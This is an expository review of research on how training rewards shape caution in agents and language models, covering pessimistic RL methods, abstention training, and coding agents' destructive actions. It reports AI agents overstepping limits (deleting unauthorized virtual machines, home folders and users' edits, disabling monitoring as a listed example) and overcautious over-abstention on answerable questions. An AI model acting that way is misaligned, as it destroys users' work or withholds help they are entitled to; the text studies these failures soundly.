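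At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of handwritten letters when the researchers computed a policy for each picture separately. The ordinary agent asked for help on about 2% and 1%. The cautious agent asked for help on only 2% of new digits, so its caution did little harm on familiar inputs. When one policy had to cover all the new pictures at once, its rates fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters, because the worst reward networks overall were not the worst for each picture.

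In another task, no action was always safe. Answering with digit d earned d + 1 points if correct and lost (d + 2)/9 points if wrong. If all ten digits are equally likely, every answer has the same average value of −0.1, but answering "9" risks a much larger loss than answering "0". Cautious policies shifted toward low digits when shown clothing. When the researchers added a help option that was only sometimes available, the cautious policies used it when they could and otherwise chose low digits.

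The last task required planning. A car on a two-lane road earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points for entering the ditch or hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, ordinary policies almost always kept driving at full speed, while cautious policies slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

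Caution therefore appeared in all four tasks without task-specific safety information, and before the agent had received any reward in the new setting. But the driving agent had relevant evidence from training. Its reward networks had learned to predict a low reward for hitting an obstacle in a ditch, and some of them predicted the same for obstacles on the road. If nothing in training had ever penalized a collision, the networks would have been much less likely to make different predictions.

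The agent also needs evidence about the safe option. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digit pictures, making the algorithm more pessimistic no longer made the agent ask for help more often on the new pictures. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help gave a steady reward of 0.25. With 10% of the pictures, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. A robot that has rarely tried gentle driving may have the same problem, because the safe option looks as uncertain as the risky one.

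Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It assumes the agent knows exactly how its actions move it between states, so only the rewards are uncertain. It also stores the policy as a table and must evaluate the policy exactly in every round, which would be impractical for a real car.

### Planning for the worse outcomes

CARL, the sandbox-trained method of Zhang and colleagues, focuses on uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions. The sandboxes vary in some hidden way, such as the width of the car the agent drives. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the effect of each action without any input identifying the sandbox, so the spread of its predictions reflects how differently an unfamiliar car might respond.

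To plan, the agent considers many possible sequences of actions. For each sequence A, the ensemble generates N possible outcomes with total rewards r₁ to r_N. In the sandbox, the agent chooses the sequence with the highest average, R(A). In the dangerous setting, Zhang and colleagues replace this score with one of two others:

R_c(A) = (1/N) · (sum of the worst (100 − c)% of the rewards)

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ·g(A)

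The first score, CARL (Reward), ignores the best c% of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues set c to 50. In the second, CARL (State), g(A) is the predicted chance of catastrophe summed over the steps of the plan, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a tight turn earns 10 points in eight of ten predicted outcomes and loses 20 in the other two, while a wide turn always earns 3. The tight turn has the better average, 4 against 3. But with c = 50, the agent counts only the worst five outcomes of each plan, so the tight turn scores −1 and the wide turn 1.5. If the agent instead predicts a 20% chance of a crash on the tight turn and none on the wide one, any λ above 5 also makes it choose the wide turn.

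Zhang and colleagues tested whether CARL could drive wider cars, balance longer poles, make a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run with a disabled foot, and rotate larger balls in a robot hand. The most informative baseline used the same kind of model and kept learning in the new setting but, unlike CARL, planned for the average outcome.

CARL (State) did slightly worse than this baseline in pole-balancing and driving when conditions resembled the sandbox, but better as conditions became less similar. With a car twice as wide as any in training, only CARL (State) managed the turn. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) scored about 1,400 and the ordinary planner scored nearly 1,200. With the longest poles, almost every method failed in almost every episode, though CARL kept the pole up for longer.

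CARL (Reward) was less reliable. It scored only about 750 on the half-cheetah, and when the balls were larger than in training, it dropped more of them than the ordinary planner did. Pessimism about reward helps only when low reward is a good sign of danger.

The researchers also compared planning with and without the catastrophe penalty, using the same trained model. The car drove more slowly and took a wider turn with the penalty, but clipped the corner without it.

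However, CARL (State) needs someone to label the catastrophic states during sandbox training. Its sandbox contains many crashes that the agent can observe. The delivery robot's simulator has no breakages to label, but engineers could let simulated boxes break and record each breakage, even without penalizing the robot.

### Safe behavior from the wrong reward

In the methods described so far, designers add some form of caution on purpose. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports caution in agents that no one had tried to make cautious.

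Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything. Because the agent can't check its guesses, most offline algorithms are pessimistic. They assign low value to actions that lead to situations outside the recordings.

Li and colleagues trained agents on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot hopping forward, but replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. Many of the agents still hopped well and stayed upright longer than the policies that had produced the recordings. In some cases, they outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

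This is because the recordings ended whenever the robot fell. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grid world that contains a key and lava. A recording stopped early if the agent touched the lava and timed out if the agent reached neither the lava nor the key. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever.

In a simplified version, the agent plans 20 steps ahead and must follow one of three recorded paths. One enters the lava at step 3, one wanders until a timeout at step 10, and one reaches the key. Touching the key earns 1 point and touching the lava loses 1. The pessimistic agent assumes it will lose 1 point for every step after a recording ends.

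| Reward in the data | Lava | Wandering | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −18 | −10 | 1 |
| All zeros | −17 | −10 | 0 |
| Negated | −16 | −10 | −1 |

The key wins every time, even when the data rewards touching the lava.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximizing the given reward while constrained to stay within the recorded situations over the long term. If every policy that meets this constraint is nearly optimal under the true reward, the agent will be too. The proof also requires the recordings to cover what the best policy would do.

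This is an exception to the pattern in this section, because the reward never encouraged safety and could even discourage it. But the agent still got information about danger from the length of the recordings. When Li and colleagues used half-cheetah recordings, which all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than plain imitation. Wrong rewards also worked poorly with recordings from many different policies, because the agent had more ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. Collecting more varied data can therefore make an agent less safe if its reward is wrong.

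The choice of algorithm also mattered. Two provably pessimistic algorithms kept the hopping robot upright for longer regardless of the reward, while CQL, another popular method, failed almost completely on a walking robot when given wrong rewards.

In a separate safety test, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost, then ran the two provably pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. The algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in circles, where their agents incurred higher safety costs.

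The delivery robot would not benefit from this effect if it learned from recordings of its ten-minute simulations. Those recordings are all the same length, and if they mostly show fast driving, a pessimistic agent will stay close to fast driving. But if an operator had stopped each recording at the first hard jolt, the longest recordings would show gentle driving, and pessimism would favor gentle driving without any explicit penalty for jolts.

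### When danger looks familiar

Ensembles and pessimistic algorithms make an agent cautious where its networks disagree or it has little or no training data. This works only if dangerous situations look unfamiliar to the agent.

The agent that asked for help on most handwritten letters usually did not ask for it on "o", "s", "i", "l" and "z", because they resemble digits. Its networks agreed on these letters, so even the most pessimistic policy answered confidently. The CoinRun result may have a similar cause, since networks trained on more levels probably agree more often, including on some jumps that they all get wrong.

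Unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not define rewards for their new pictures, so their experiments show that the agent asked for help, but not whether it needed to. A delivery robot with the same kind of caution might slow down for a new carpet.

The problem is worse for the glassware if the glasses arrive in the same brown boxes as the books did, with the same weight. The robot's networks then receive the same input for both, so their predictions differ by the same amount for both. Any threshold that makes the robot slow down for glass will make it slow down just as often for books, no matter how many networks are added.

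The robot needs information from outside its training, such as a label on the box or a better prior. Suppose its designers estimate a 10% chance that a shift's cargo is glass, and that fast driving would break 60% of glass boxes. The expected breakage rate from fast driving is then 6%, which is above the one-in-twenty threshold where gentle driving becomes the better choice. If the robot can't detect breakages, it should drive gently from the first box.

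If the robot can detect breakages, the best policy for ordinary wine glasses is probably to drive fast and slow down after the first broken box, since one breakage costs far less than a whole shift of needlessly slow driving. If even one breakage would be unacceptable, the robot should drive gently until someone tells it what the boxes contain.

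## Caution in language models and coding agents

A language model that replies "I don't know" is like the delivery robot that stays put at an unfamiliar fork. Both give up a chance of reward to avoid a mistake, and a reward based only on correctness gives them no reason to do so. Researchers have measured fairly directly how such a reward affects abstention. There is less evidence for coding agents, whose mistakes can destroy files.

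### When guessing pays

Under a correctness-only reward, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. Suppose instead that the developer subtracts c points for each wrong answer. A model that would be right with probability p then earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, which beats the 0 it gets for abstaining only when:

p > c/(1 + c)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

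Developers can set the same thresholds by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns r and a wrong answer has no penalty, the model should answer only when p is above r. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore creates the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for errors.

A correctness-only reward directly reduces abstention only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. On an unanswerable question, every response earns 0, so the policy gradient doesn't push abstention either way. Any loss of abstention on these questions has to come from training on other questions, which changes the shared weights.

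### The hallucination tax

That loss is large. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

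The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contains 600 math word problems from a dataset called UMWP, and the second contains 246 math problems that the researchers had made unanswerable and checked by hand. The third, SelfAware, contains 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

Abstention fell in all four models. The instruction-tuned Qwen model abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 1% or less on both mathematical sets. The four models' average abstention rates started between 0 and about 20%, so training removed most of an already weak tendency to abstain.

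To restore it, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had another model, o3-mini, edit the originals, for example by deleting a condition or making a key quantity ambiguous. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and found about 87% correct. "I don't know" earned 1 point on these problems, and the reward on ordinary problems stayed the same. The table gives abstention rates after ordinary training and after training with 10% of the problems replaced.

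| Model | Word problems | Edited problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, though all four models lost between 3 and 10 points on a 40-problem contest.

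The transfer to factual questions is striking because every unanswerable problem in training was mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were also mathematical, so a model that answered well-posed mathematics problems and said "I don't know" to everything else would have done just as well. The results therefore don't show how often the retrained models refuse factual questions they could have answered.

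The share of unanswerable problems matters because this reward still has no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a fraction u of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't distinguish them from the solvable ones. Abstaining then earns an average reward of u, and answering earns (1 − u)·p, where p is now the model's success rate on solvable problems of that kind. Abstaining is better whenever p is below u/(1 − u). That cutoff is 1% when u is 1%, 11% when u is 10%, and 43% when u is 30%. When u is 50%, the cutoff reaches 100%, so the model never gains by answering.

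Real models can often spot a missing condition, so they do better than this, but the experiments show the same tendency. At a 1% share, average abstention stayed at or below about 25%. At a 50% share, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The small mathematics model hardly learned to abstain with a 10% share but reached about 90% with a 30% share. The two instruction-tuned models often learned within 50 training steps, while the untuned Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. These differences may have arisen because the slower models rarely produced "I don't know" in their rollouts, leaving training with little to reinforce, but Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

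### Teaching a model to say what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) set out to train a model that abstains and explains why. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points and a correct account of the missing information earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1.

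They also trained versions with parts of this recipe removed and tried the original model with five examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable. The table gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original model with five examples in its prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
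| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The version trained without unanswerable questions had the highest accuracy and almost never abstained. Since its training was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that abstention disappears when training never rewards it.

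The five examples in the prompt raised the original model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without changing its weights, and its rate of correctly explaining what was missing rose from 0.6% to 44.4%. The full training raised abstention by only about 9 percentage points more than the examples did. Most of the improvement in this kind of caution therefore came from getting the small model to use its existing ability to notice missing information. The same prompt did not make a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model abstain more often, although its correct explanations rose from 2.3% to 36.7%.

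Abstain-R1 learned to identify defective questions, which is a narrower skill than caution in general. On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores 2 points below a correct answer and 1 point below a wrong one, so guessing always earns more reward than abstaining, even when the question is too hard for the model.

### A small reward that made an agent give up

Rewarding abstention on every question would address that, but it can fail badly. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining a fixed amount r.

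When abstaining earned no reward (r = 0), the trained agent answered 49.3% of test questions correctly and abstained on 1.7%. With r = 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and got none right, earning about 0.05 points per question instead of nearly 0.5.

This probably happens because the agent samples abstentions more often than correct answers. Abstaining takes one easy step, while a correct answer takes several good searches that the agent has yet to learn. The threshold formula can't explain the result, because the best policy at r = 0.05 answers whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being correct. The usual form of GRPO makes the sampling problem worse, because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight attempts fail and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether r is 0.05 or 0.75. On questions the agent can't yet solve, even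 a tiny reward therefore pushes it toward abstaining as strongly as a large one would. Once the agent mostly abstains, it no longer practices searching.

Fine-tuning the model first on 5,000 search examples from a stronger model prevented the collapse. With r = 0.2, this agent abstained on 23.9% of questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 48.8%, while the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 64.9%. With r = 0.8, that share reached 74.7%. The agent was still overconfident, because one that answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being correct would have been right on at least 80% of its answers.

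Adding unanswerable questions worked for Shi and colleagues but not for this fine-tuned agent, which abstained on only 1.8% of test questions even when 30% of its training questions were unanswerable. The agent had hardly ever abstained after fine-tuning, so its rollouts may have contained too few abstentions to reinforce. Without the fine-tuning, the model trained on the same mixture abstained on 52.2% of test questions.

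Zhang and colleagues' remedy sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first measure p, how often an ordinarily trained agent solves the question, then start the reward at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the starting reward is about 0.13 for a question the agent solves half the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time. They also lower the reward when a batch contains too many abstentions. The fine-tuned agent got 52.9% of all questions right and 66.2% of those it answered. Both figures are better than with the fixed reward of 0.2. The experiments used one main model and one type of task, so it remains uncertain how well the agent would judge its chances elsewhere.

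### Abstention on unfamiliar material

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a harder test of transfer. Its benchmark has 700 questions about the game Minecraft that older wiki pages answer, and 300 about features that the wiki documented only after the March 2025 cutoff. A model can search the old pages, which often contain related but insufficient information. For example, the pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not the copper armor that a player asks about.

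The researchers count a response as a correct abstention only if it states that the model lacks the information. Some models instead generate the claim that copper horse armor doesn't exist, which they have no information to support.

Three models that other groups had trained to abstain, including Abstain-R1, abstained correctly more often than their starting models, but they also refused more questions that they could have answered. In the most extreme case, Trust-Align 3B, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. When the researchers compared these models with 40 combinations of ordinary models and settings, they found that training had only moved them along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering. The comparison for Abstain-R1 also involved a different prompt, so its change doesn't come from training alone.

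Giving models more search or reasoning also made them less cautious. Letting them request up to two extra rounds of search lowered average correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Without any search, turning on extended reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. This may be because a model with more material or more time to reason finds something that looks like an answer.

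### Why deletion is free in a sandbox

In a sandbox that resets after each rollout, a coding agent that deletes the wrong files loses at most a point, and it loses nothing if the files don't affect the tests.

Deletion may even be useful in a sandbox. Suppose an agent finds changes in a repository that it doesn't recognize and that make a test fail. One Git command discards every change not yet saved to the project's history. If the agent is working alone in the sandbox, the changes are probably left over from its own earlier attempts, and discarding them quickly restores a known state. On a developer's laptop, the same command could delete hours of the developer's work.

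Suppose that discarding the changes raises the agent's chance of passing the tests from 60% to 62%, but on real computers destroys someone's work one time in 500. In the sandbox, where the score doesn't depend on the harm from lost work, the command adds an average of 0.02 points. On real computers, it is worth using only if destroying someone's work does less harm than completing ten tasks does good.

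The abstention formula also applies here. If deleting the right directory earns 1 point and deleting the wrong one loses 999, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure before deleting is better than doing nothing. If it can ask the user first and still get 0.9 points, the threshold rises to 99.99%.

### Training with a simulated user

Developers have seen this problem in their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document released with one of the company's coding models, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. To address this, OpenAI added a simulated user during reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned extra reward if it did not revert them.

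OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published three months earlier, describes the same training and a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. Later cards added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long rollout while leaving a simulated user's work alone. The table gives the scores, out of 1, that OpenAI reported up to April 2026.

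| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Long clean-up: user's work preserved | Long clean-up: own changes fully reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The rise from 0.70 to 0.75 comes closest to measuring the simulated user's effect, but the two models also differ in other ways. The score then barely changed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which describes the same training. It jumped to 0.88 when OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting. Some of that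 improvement may therefore come from the prompt, and none of these results compares the same model with and without the simulated user.

The long clean-up test gives better evidence about transfer. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the original test but preserved the user's work only 8% of the time in a long clean-up, a lower rate than its predecessor's. OpenAI then trained its agents specifically on this situation, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Preservation rose to 53%, while the score on the original test stayed about the same. The caution that GPT-5.3-Codex had learned, or that its prompt supplied, evidently did not extend to a closely related task. This narrowness is one reason to consider training models on general principles as well as on specific cases.

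An agent can preserve a user's files by doing nothing, so the last column matters too. GPT-5.4 often left the user's work alone but fully reverted its own changes only 18% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did so 52% of the time, with little change in how often it preserved the user's work.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the models to avoid overwriting users' data without the extra cautious prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an avoidance score of 0.83 for the largest version, Sol, and 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. Both scored 0.44 on completing the task correctly without overwriting anything, so they failed this combined test more than half the time, though its tasks are deliberately difficult.

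Models do much better when a written policy tells them when to ask. In tests of computer use, OpenAI puts a confirmation policy in the system message and trains its models to follow it. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. These tests differ too much from the file tests for a direct comparison, but they suggest that an agent can ask reliably when told which actions require it. Asking too much is also a problem, and OpenAI has a separate test for agents that seek needless confirmation to avoid a task.

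### Severe actions in ordinary work

Tests like these tempt the agent to misbehave, so they can't show how often agents do damage in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI takes records of its own employees' work with coding agents, cuts each one off partway, and has the new model continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor then grades the model's final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling a monitoring system or uploading private data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 requires the behavior to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

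The monitor rated 0.01% of these turns severity 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It probably misses few clear cases. On 21 real transcripts that people had labeled severity 3, it caught 97.6% over repeated runs, although it assigned severity 3 or above to only 69% of borderline transcripts.

Among less severe problems, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was more likely to act as if existing work were its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, and take action when the user had only asked a question. An agent that had usually worked alone in a sandbox would likely treat existing work as its own, though this behavior could have other causes.

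GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about coding agents, a preview card from June reported destructive behavior in 0.019% of simulated cases for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. In a sample of 100,000 cases, that would be 19 events against 3, so the sixfold ratio may be imprecise. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 0.01%, because that rate covers every kind of severity-3 action and OpenAI says its severity levels are not directly comparable between cards. OpenAI's final card describes an increase of similar size when the company monitored employees' real use of Sol, and says that absolute rates remained low. Even so, at the simulated rate of 0.019%, a million cases would include about 190 destructive ones.

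In one case, a user gave Sol permission to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasizes persistence.

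### The home-directory deletions

In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions entire production databases being deleted and a developer losing nearly everything on a Mac.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), he said the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky commands. The agent tried to create a temporary directory by changing HOME, a setting that normally contains the location of the user's personal folder. It then deleted that folder by mistake.

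This mistake would rarely matter in a disposable container, where the home folder usually contains nothing of value, but on a personal computer that folder can contain years of work. Printing the folder's location before deleting it would have taken one extra command, but such a check seldom earns any reward in a sandbox.

By OpenAI's account, the agent in these deletions meant to remove a temporary folder and got the location wrong, whereas in the virtual-machine case the agent deliberately chose targets it had no permission to delete. A rule about asking permission would address the virtual-machine case but might well miss these deletions, since few users expect an agent to ask before deleting its own temporary files.

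Nobody has published the number of sessions in which GPT-5.6 ran with full access, so we can't calculate a rate from the reports. According to Techzine, OpenAI responded by changing the instructions it gives the model, steering users toward safer permission settings, and adding other safeguards. Those changes could reduce the damage considerably even if the model's tendencies stayed the same.

### Are free mistakes in training the cause?

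Coding agents may delete things because training didn't penalize deletion. This explanation is plausible and fits the agents' trouble with other people's edits, but OpenAI's records don't rule out several others.

The main alternative explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing difficult tasks, which could make them persist past obstacles even if training also penalized every deletion. More capable agents also get longer jobs and wider permissions, so they have more opportunities to do harm. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the model, its safety training and the amount of cautious prompting, and any of these could have affected the results.

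OpenAI's training with a simulated user only partly supports the claim that agents lose caution when training doesn't reward it. Agents rewarded for leaving the user's work alone apparently got better at it, which suggests that a reward can add caution. But earlier training without that reward may not have removed any, because the models may never have had much caution in those situations.

Liang and colleagues' experiment on abstention separates these possibilities better, because it compares the original model with versions trained with and without cases where abstaining pays. A similar experiment on deletion could start from one coding model and train several copies on the same tasks:

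- One works alone in the sandbox, as most agents do now.
- Another shares the sandbox with files that belong to someone else, which it can destroy without losing reward.
- A third has the same files but loses a point for destroying them.
- A fourth is like the third but also earns more for persisting through obstacles.

All four would get the same prompts and turn limits, and the researchers would compare them at equal success rates. If the second copy destroyed more than the original model, training without a penalty for mistakes had reduced its caution. If the second matched the original and only the third improved, that training had only failed to add caution. The fourth would show whether rewarding persistence undoes the effect of the penalty.

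The test should use places that no copy saw in training, such as a shared drive or a live server, since GPT-5.3-Codex's results showed that success on one file test can reveal little about performance on another. It should also include harmless deletions, or an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score. The researchers could also ask each copy which commands are dangerous, to identify copies that can recognize these commands but run them anyway.

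Ordinary work would be a poor setting for the comparison because severe actions are rare. The researchers would need roughly 235,000 turns from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of these actions from 0.01% to 0.02%. If they used scenarios difficult enough to raise the rates to 10% and 20%, they would need only about 200. They could use those scenarios to learn which kind of training makes an agent more destructive, but they would still need deployment records to learn how often such situations arise.

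## Conserving resources after training in abundance

In the best-known experiment on agents and scarce resources, the resource was scarce in training and plentiful in testing, the reverse of the delivery robot's problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game set in mazes that contain keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Keys earn nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

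In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, every key lets the agent open one more chest. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five keys, yet the trained agent routinely collected all ten before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues do not report how many keys the agent wasted, but they do report that it earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training. Even when the agent went on to open every chest, collecting extra keys first reduced the discounted value of the chests it opened later. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 100-step delay would reduce that value by about 10%.

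Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agent still moved through the mazes competently but seemed to pursue keys instead of open chests. An agent that got stuck in corners of the new mazes would also get little reward, but that would be a capability failure.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a rollout τ. The probability of τ is p_agt(τ) if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, and p_dev(τ) if a fixed rule with no goal did. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the estimated probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was above 99.9% for one that walked to the goal's old location and 7% for one that wandered at random until it found a familiar path.

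Fetching another key was always worthwhile in the training mazes, so the agent had no chance to learn when to stop. Varied training can teach this. In another game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run there and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error.

The keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test, where the agent hoarded them even though it no longer needed to. This shows that a policy can ignore how much of a resource is available, even when the whole supply is visible on the screen. It doesn't show that an agent trained with plenty will fail to save.

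### An agent that learned while thinking was free

In a smaller experiment on the change from plenty to scarcity, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained a simple agent that stores action values. Before each task, the agent observed the task's difficulty and deadline and chose one of five ways to think, from fast and inaccurate to slow and accurate. Thinking took no time in one version of training, but used up time before the deadline in the other.

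The agent trained where thinking took no time chose the slowest method in about 94% of episodes. When the researchers then made thinking take time, it missed 79% of its deadlines and succeeded on 16% of tasks. The agent trained where thinking took time used the slowest method in 21% of episodes, missed no deadlines and succeeded on 47% of tasks. The gap was larger when several tasks shared one timeline, because slow thinking on early tasks made later ones late. In that setting, the first agent succeeded on 8% of tasks and the second on 50%.

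The first agent had all the information it needed about deadlines. But slow thinking had always been the best choice in training, however urgent the task, so its stored values gave it no reason to hurry.

An agent can run out of a resource for other reasons. The delivery robot might never check its battery, might check but misjudge how many trips the remaining charge allows, or might correctly predict that the charge won't last and still drive fast. A warning light could fix the first problem and a better forecast the second, but the third probably requires a different policy.

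### Telling a model to hurry

Li and colleagues also ran the cleanest comparison in language models. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems. Each problem came with one of four instructions about time, which they matched to budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The most urgent told the model to answer immediately, and the least urgent told it that it had a lot of time to think.

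Two copies earned a reward for any correct answer, with responses cut off at 8,000 tokens for one and 16,000 for the other. The third earned a reward only if its answer was correct and within the budget. The researchers then tested all three and the original model on new problems with a limit of about 33,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy when urgent | Correct within 1,000 tokens | Average tokens when urgent | Average tokens with a lot of time |
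|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.407 | 0.000 | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correctness only, 16,000-token cutoff | 0.782 | 0.037 | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correctness only, 8,000-token cutoff | 0.786 | 0.284 | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Rewarded for meeting the budget | 0.765 | 0.733 | 472 | 1,124 |

The model trained with budgets lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on urgent problems, which is within the margin of error, so the other two models' long answers were mostly unnecessary. With the 2,000-token budget, however, the budget-trained model's accuracy was 0.691, compared with 0.772 for the correctness-only model with the shorter cutoff.

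The figures of 0.284 and 0.037 make the correctness-only models look worse at following the instruction than they were, because the prompts never mentioned a number of tokens. Only the budget-trained model had a chance to learn that "urgent" meant 1,000. A fairer measure is how much each model shortened its answers when told to hurry. The correctness-only models used 22% and 9% fewer tokens than when given plenty of time, while the budget-trained model used 58% fewer. (Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 421 and 1,409 tokens for the budget-trained model, which would make the reduction 70%.) The correctness-only models seem to have responded slightly to the instruction, so their main failure was in acting on it. The experiment can't test whether they could estimate their own token use, since they had no figure to aim for.

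It also doesn't show that correctness-only training made the model wasteful, since the original model was the most wasteful of the four and training made it both more accurate and briefer. The 8,000-token cutoff probably explains much of this. A response that reached it without an answer earned no reward, so the model had some incentive to be brief even though the scoring rule didn't include length.

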